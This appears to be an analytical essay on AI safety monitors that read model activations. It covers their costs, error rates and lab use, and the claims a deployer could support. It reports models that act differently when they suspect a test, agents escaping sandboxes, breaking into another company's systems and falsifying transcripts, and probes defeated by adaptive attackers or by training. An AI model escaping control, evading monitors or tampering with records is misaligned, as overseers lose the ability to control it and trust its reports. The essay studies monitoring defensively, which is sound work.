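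In Google DeepMind's cascade, a probe handles the clear cases and a language model handles the uncertain ones. This cost about a fiftieth as much as sending everything to Gemini 2.5 Flash, but requests that the probe confidently clears never reach the language model. If the probe confidently clears ten of the 100 harmful requests, the cascade can catch at most 90, even if the language model makes no mistakes. A deployer could also send a random sample of cleared requests to the language model, but at these rates a 1 per cent sample would include any of the ten missed attacks only about a tenth of the time.

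Monitoring accounts instead of single requests may help more. A person who makes 20 harmful requests, each with a 90 per cent chance of detection, will get at least one through 88 per cent of the time, but will set off 18 alarms on average. An honest user who makes 20 requests will set off an average of 0.2. These figures assume that each request is caught or missed independently, which is no longer true once somebody finds a kind of request that the monitor always misses.

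### What laboratories say about their own monitors

The three leading American laboratories have all reported using activation-reading tools in their safety work. Kramár and colleagues, writing about Google DeepMind's probes in Gemini, cite work arguing that protection against attackers who adapt is extremely hard and perhaps impossible. They present the probes as one measure alongside others, including action against individual users.

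OpenAI monitors its own AI agents for misbehaviour with a layered system, and activation probes are the lowest layer, "Layer 0" (*How we detect frontier model misalignment*, 2026). The higher layers are a model that reviews activity, an agent that investigates, a further automated investigation, and people. Long agent runs need such layers because false alarms add up over many steps, as they do over many tokens. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current traffic, and uses red teams.

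Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted towards work likely to help with safety now or within about 18 months. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that it has become more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read activations.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that translates activations into text, which Anthropic has used to audit a model. The tool consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from it. Training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding, so the description has to carry information about the activation.

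Describing activations in words avoids an SAE's fixed dictionary but probably has some of the same problems. When many features are active, a description of limited length has to leave something out, much as a TopK SAE does. Training also doesn't explicitly reward faithful descriptions, and two models trained together could in principle settle on wording that helps them rebuild the activation but misleads a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their case studies with independent methods.

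*Technical primer: The monitorability of frontier AI systems* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), says of monitoring in general that many techniques are new and that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood.

### How much weight should internal readings carry?

The simplest argument for probes is that they are cheap to run. The model already computes its activations to answer a request, so the only extra work is running a small classifier on them. Checking each request with a second language model as capable as the first could double the cost of serving it. A deployer can therefore afford to run a probe on all traffic, including requests that nobody would pay to check in any other way.

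Activations can also contain evidence that is missing from a model's outputs. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but its outputs didn't mention it. Such evidence may become more valuable. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

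*Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes an earlier case from the report Anthropic published with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model did not misbehave in any of 100 scenarios designed to elicit misbehaviour, but its output in over 80 per cent of them included a suspicion that it was being tested. Researchers then steered the model away from directions that seemed to represent this suspicion. Its output mentioned tests less often, and it misbehaved in up to 8 or 9 per cent of scenarios when steered away from some of these directions.

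Strong steering can damage a model's behaviour in general, but random directions didn't have the same effect, so general damage is a less likely explanation. The result shows that the score of zero depended partly on the model recognising the test. It doesn't show that the model had been hiding bad intentions, and even the highest rate was below its predecessor's, at about 11 per cent. The researchers had full access to the model and nobody was trying to mislead them, so the result supports using activations in audits more than in monitors under attack.

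AI agents can also tamper with written records. In July 2026, agents running a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped from their isolated environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators from METR, which evaluates AI systems, found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts METR examined. A monitor that reads activations wouldn't depend on those transcripts. But as Henry notes, OpenAI has said that its existing monitor of written reasoning would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in if it had been running. The incident is therefore a better argument for running monitors than for preferring one kind over another.

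Probes may also make an attacker's job harder, but the evidence for this is thin. Bailey and colleagues found that designing inputs to defeat monitors reduced the attacker's performance somewhat on a harder task, but the probes at Google DeepMind gave little protection against people who adapted to them. Satisfying two constraints is usually harder for an attacker than satisfying one, but how much harder has to be measured for each control.

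The main objection to such a control is that it has no worst-case guarantee. Existing certificates cover small changes to images, not arbitrary text. An attacker can also sometimes change a tool's reading without changing the model's behaviour much, so a low reading doesn't rule out harmful behaviour. A high reading doesn't prove bad intent either. Henry says his own probes detect the presence of a concept, and a novelist and a poisoner may both ask about the same poison.

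The best-known case against relying on interpretability tools alone is *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), by Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind. It responds to "The Urgency of Interpretability", in which Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that interpretability is a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards because a deceptive AI can say whatever people want to hear but would find it much harder to fake its internal processes. Nanda once believed this, but now argues that it holds judging a model by its outputs and judging it by its internals to different standards. Superposition and the errors of current tools prevent confident conclusions from activations even if the model isn't trying to hide anything.

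Nanda concluded that neither approach could be highly reliable against an AI far more capable than people. He suggested that "highly reliable" could roughly mean a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping a catastrophe. He still wanted interpretability among the defences, because its errors may differ from those of other methods. The second row of the table holds only if they do. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), which Nanda co-wrote, describes how his team moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to solving particular problems.

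Nanda considered monitoring a model's written reasoning a more promising place to start. One commenter on Nanda's post doubted that this would still work on the models that most need controlling, since they may reason in a form people can't read. Another argued that companies train chatbots heavily to seem friendly, so a deployed model's outputs may be a worse guide than its internals. Nanda agreed in principle but thought some tests of outputs could work despite that training.

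A more ambitious reply proposed a way to avoid having to prove that a model contains no deception. If researchers understood 99.9 per cent of a model, they could run only that part and leave out the rest. Others objected that the best explanations so far account for perhaps 20 to 50 per cent of the small parts they describe. One added that the exact strengths of the latents in an SAE's reconstruction may carry information that their labels don't cover. For now this objection seems decisive, because a false or misleading latent is still present when a model runs on the reconstruction.

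When asked whether newer probes with 95 to 99 per cent accuracy changed the picture, Nanda said he would be shocked if probes could give more than 99 per cent confidence on unfamiliar inputs to new generations of models, though he thought it might be possible in a well-studied domain. The failures of probes on unfamiliar text give his forecast some support.

### Users who craft inputs and models that change

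A user who crafts an input can change the text but not the model's weights, so they can only cause activations that some text produces. Nearly all the evidence on altered tokens, typos, jailbreaks and interference concerns this kind of attacker.

Training removes that limit, because updating the weights can change the activation that any text produces. Even ordinary updates, which don't push the model to avoid a probe, may make the probe out of date. The risk is greater if developers reward the model for low probe scores, since training may then lower the scores without removing the behaviour the probe was meant to detect. Henry describes an experiment in which Bailey and colleagues reduced a probe's recall to zero, but only with access to the probe or control over the training.

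There is much less evidence about this second threat. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* covers only misuse directed by users and leaves open whether its probes would still work on models that try to avoid monitoring. It also proposes studying probe scores as a training signal. Training on those scores might improve the model, but the deployer would need a different probe, kept out of training, to check whether it had.

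Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes caught agents with secret instructions to carry out a side task, which is closer to the problem. But those agents received their instructions in words, and nobody had trained them to mislead the probes. The falsified transcripts at OpenAI show that agents will interfere with written records, but not that they can control their activations.

Participants in the discussion of Nanda's post also disagreed about how soon interpretations go out of date when a model keeps learning after release. One expected this to happen quickly. Another thought it would take a sizeable fraction of the original training effort, unless the training worked directly against the tools, and that developers could feasibly retrain an SAE when necessary. In either case, an error rate measured on one version of a model may not hold for the next.

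### Claims a deployer could support

Outside testers need claims specific enough to be shown false. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes six that independent evaluators working inside a company could check. Three of them are that monitors run wherever the company uses its models internally, that they would detect an AI agent operating without authorisation, and that they can be trusted. That last claim matters partly because developers often build monitors from their own internal models, so a monitor could share the weaknesses of the model it monitors. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced independent assessments of this general kind by Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

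For a monitor that reads activations, the table sets out what a deployer could reasonably claim today.

| Claim | Test needed | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor has a known error rate on ordinary traffic | Sources left out of training, human checks on labels, and a threshold fixed before the test | Error rates on new subjects, languages or prompt lengths |
| It slows down a specified kind of attacker | A red team that knows the control, with its time, access and success rate published | What a better-funded team could do |
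| It adds to the other checks | All checks run on the same attacks, with a count of those that every check missed | Whether attackers can find weaknesses common to all |
| It still works after an update | The full test repeated on the new model, including past incidents | Changes that the old tests don't cover |

The first claim needs more data than most published tests contain. For half of the alarms in the earlier example to be genuine, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 1 per cent to about 1 in 110,000. If a monitor raises no false alarms on n harmless requests, its true false-positive rate is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence, so demonstrating a rate this low would take about 330,000 harmless requests with no false alarms. Recall is also uncertain, since a monitor that catches 90 of 100 test attacks could have a true recall from 82 to 95 per cent.

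Those ranges apply only when the test cases are a random sample of what the monitor will face. Attackers don't submit random samples, so the second claim has to describe a specific team and its effort rather than give a rate for attackers in general. Publishing failed defences would also help, because a deployer learns more from knowing that a red team got through in two days than from being told only that the monitor "performed well".

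A deployer can't support the claim that a request is safe if it sets off no alarm. In the example, such a request has about a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful, but mostly because harmful requests are rare. The absence of an alarm lowers the odds only by a factor of ten, and hardly at all if the request comes from someone who has learned to evade the monitor reliably.
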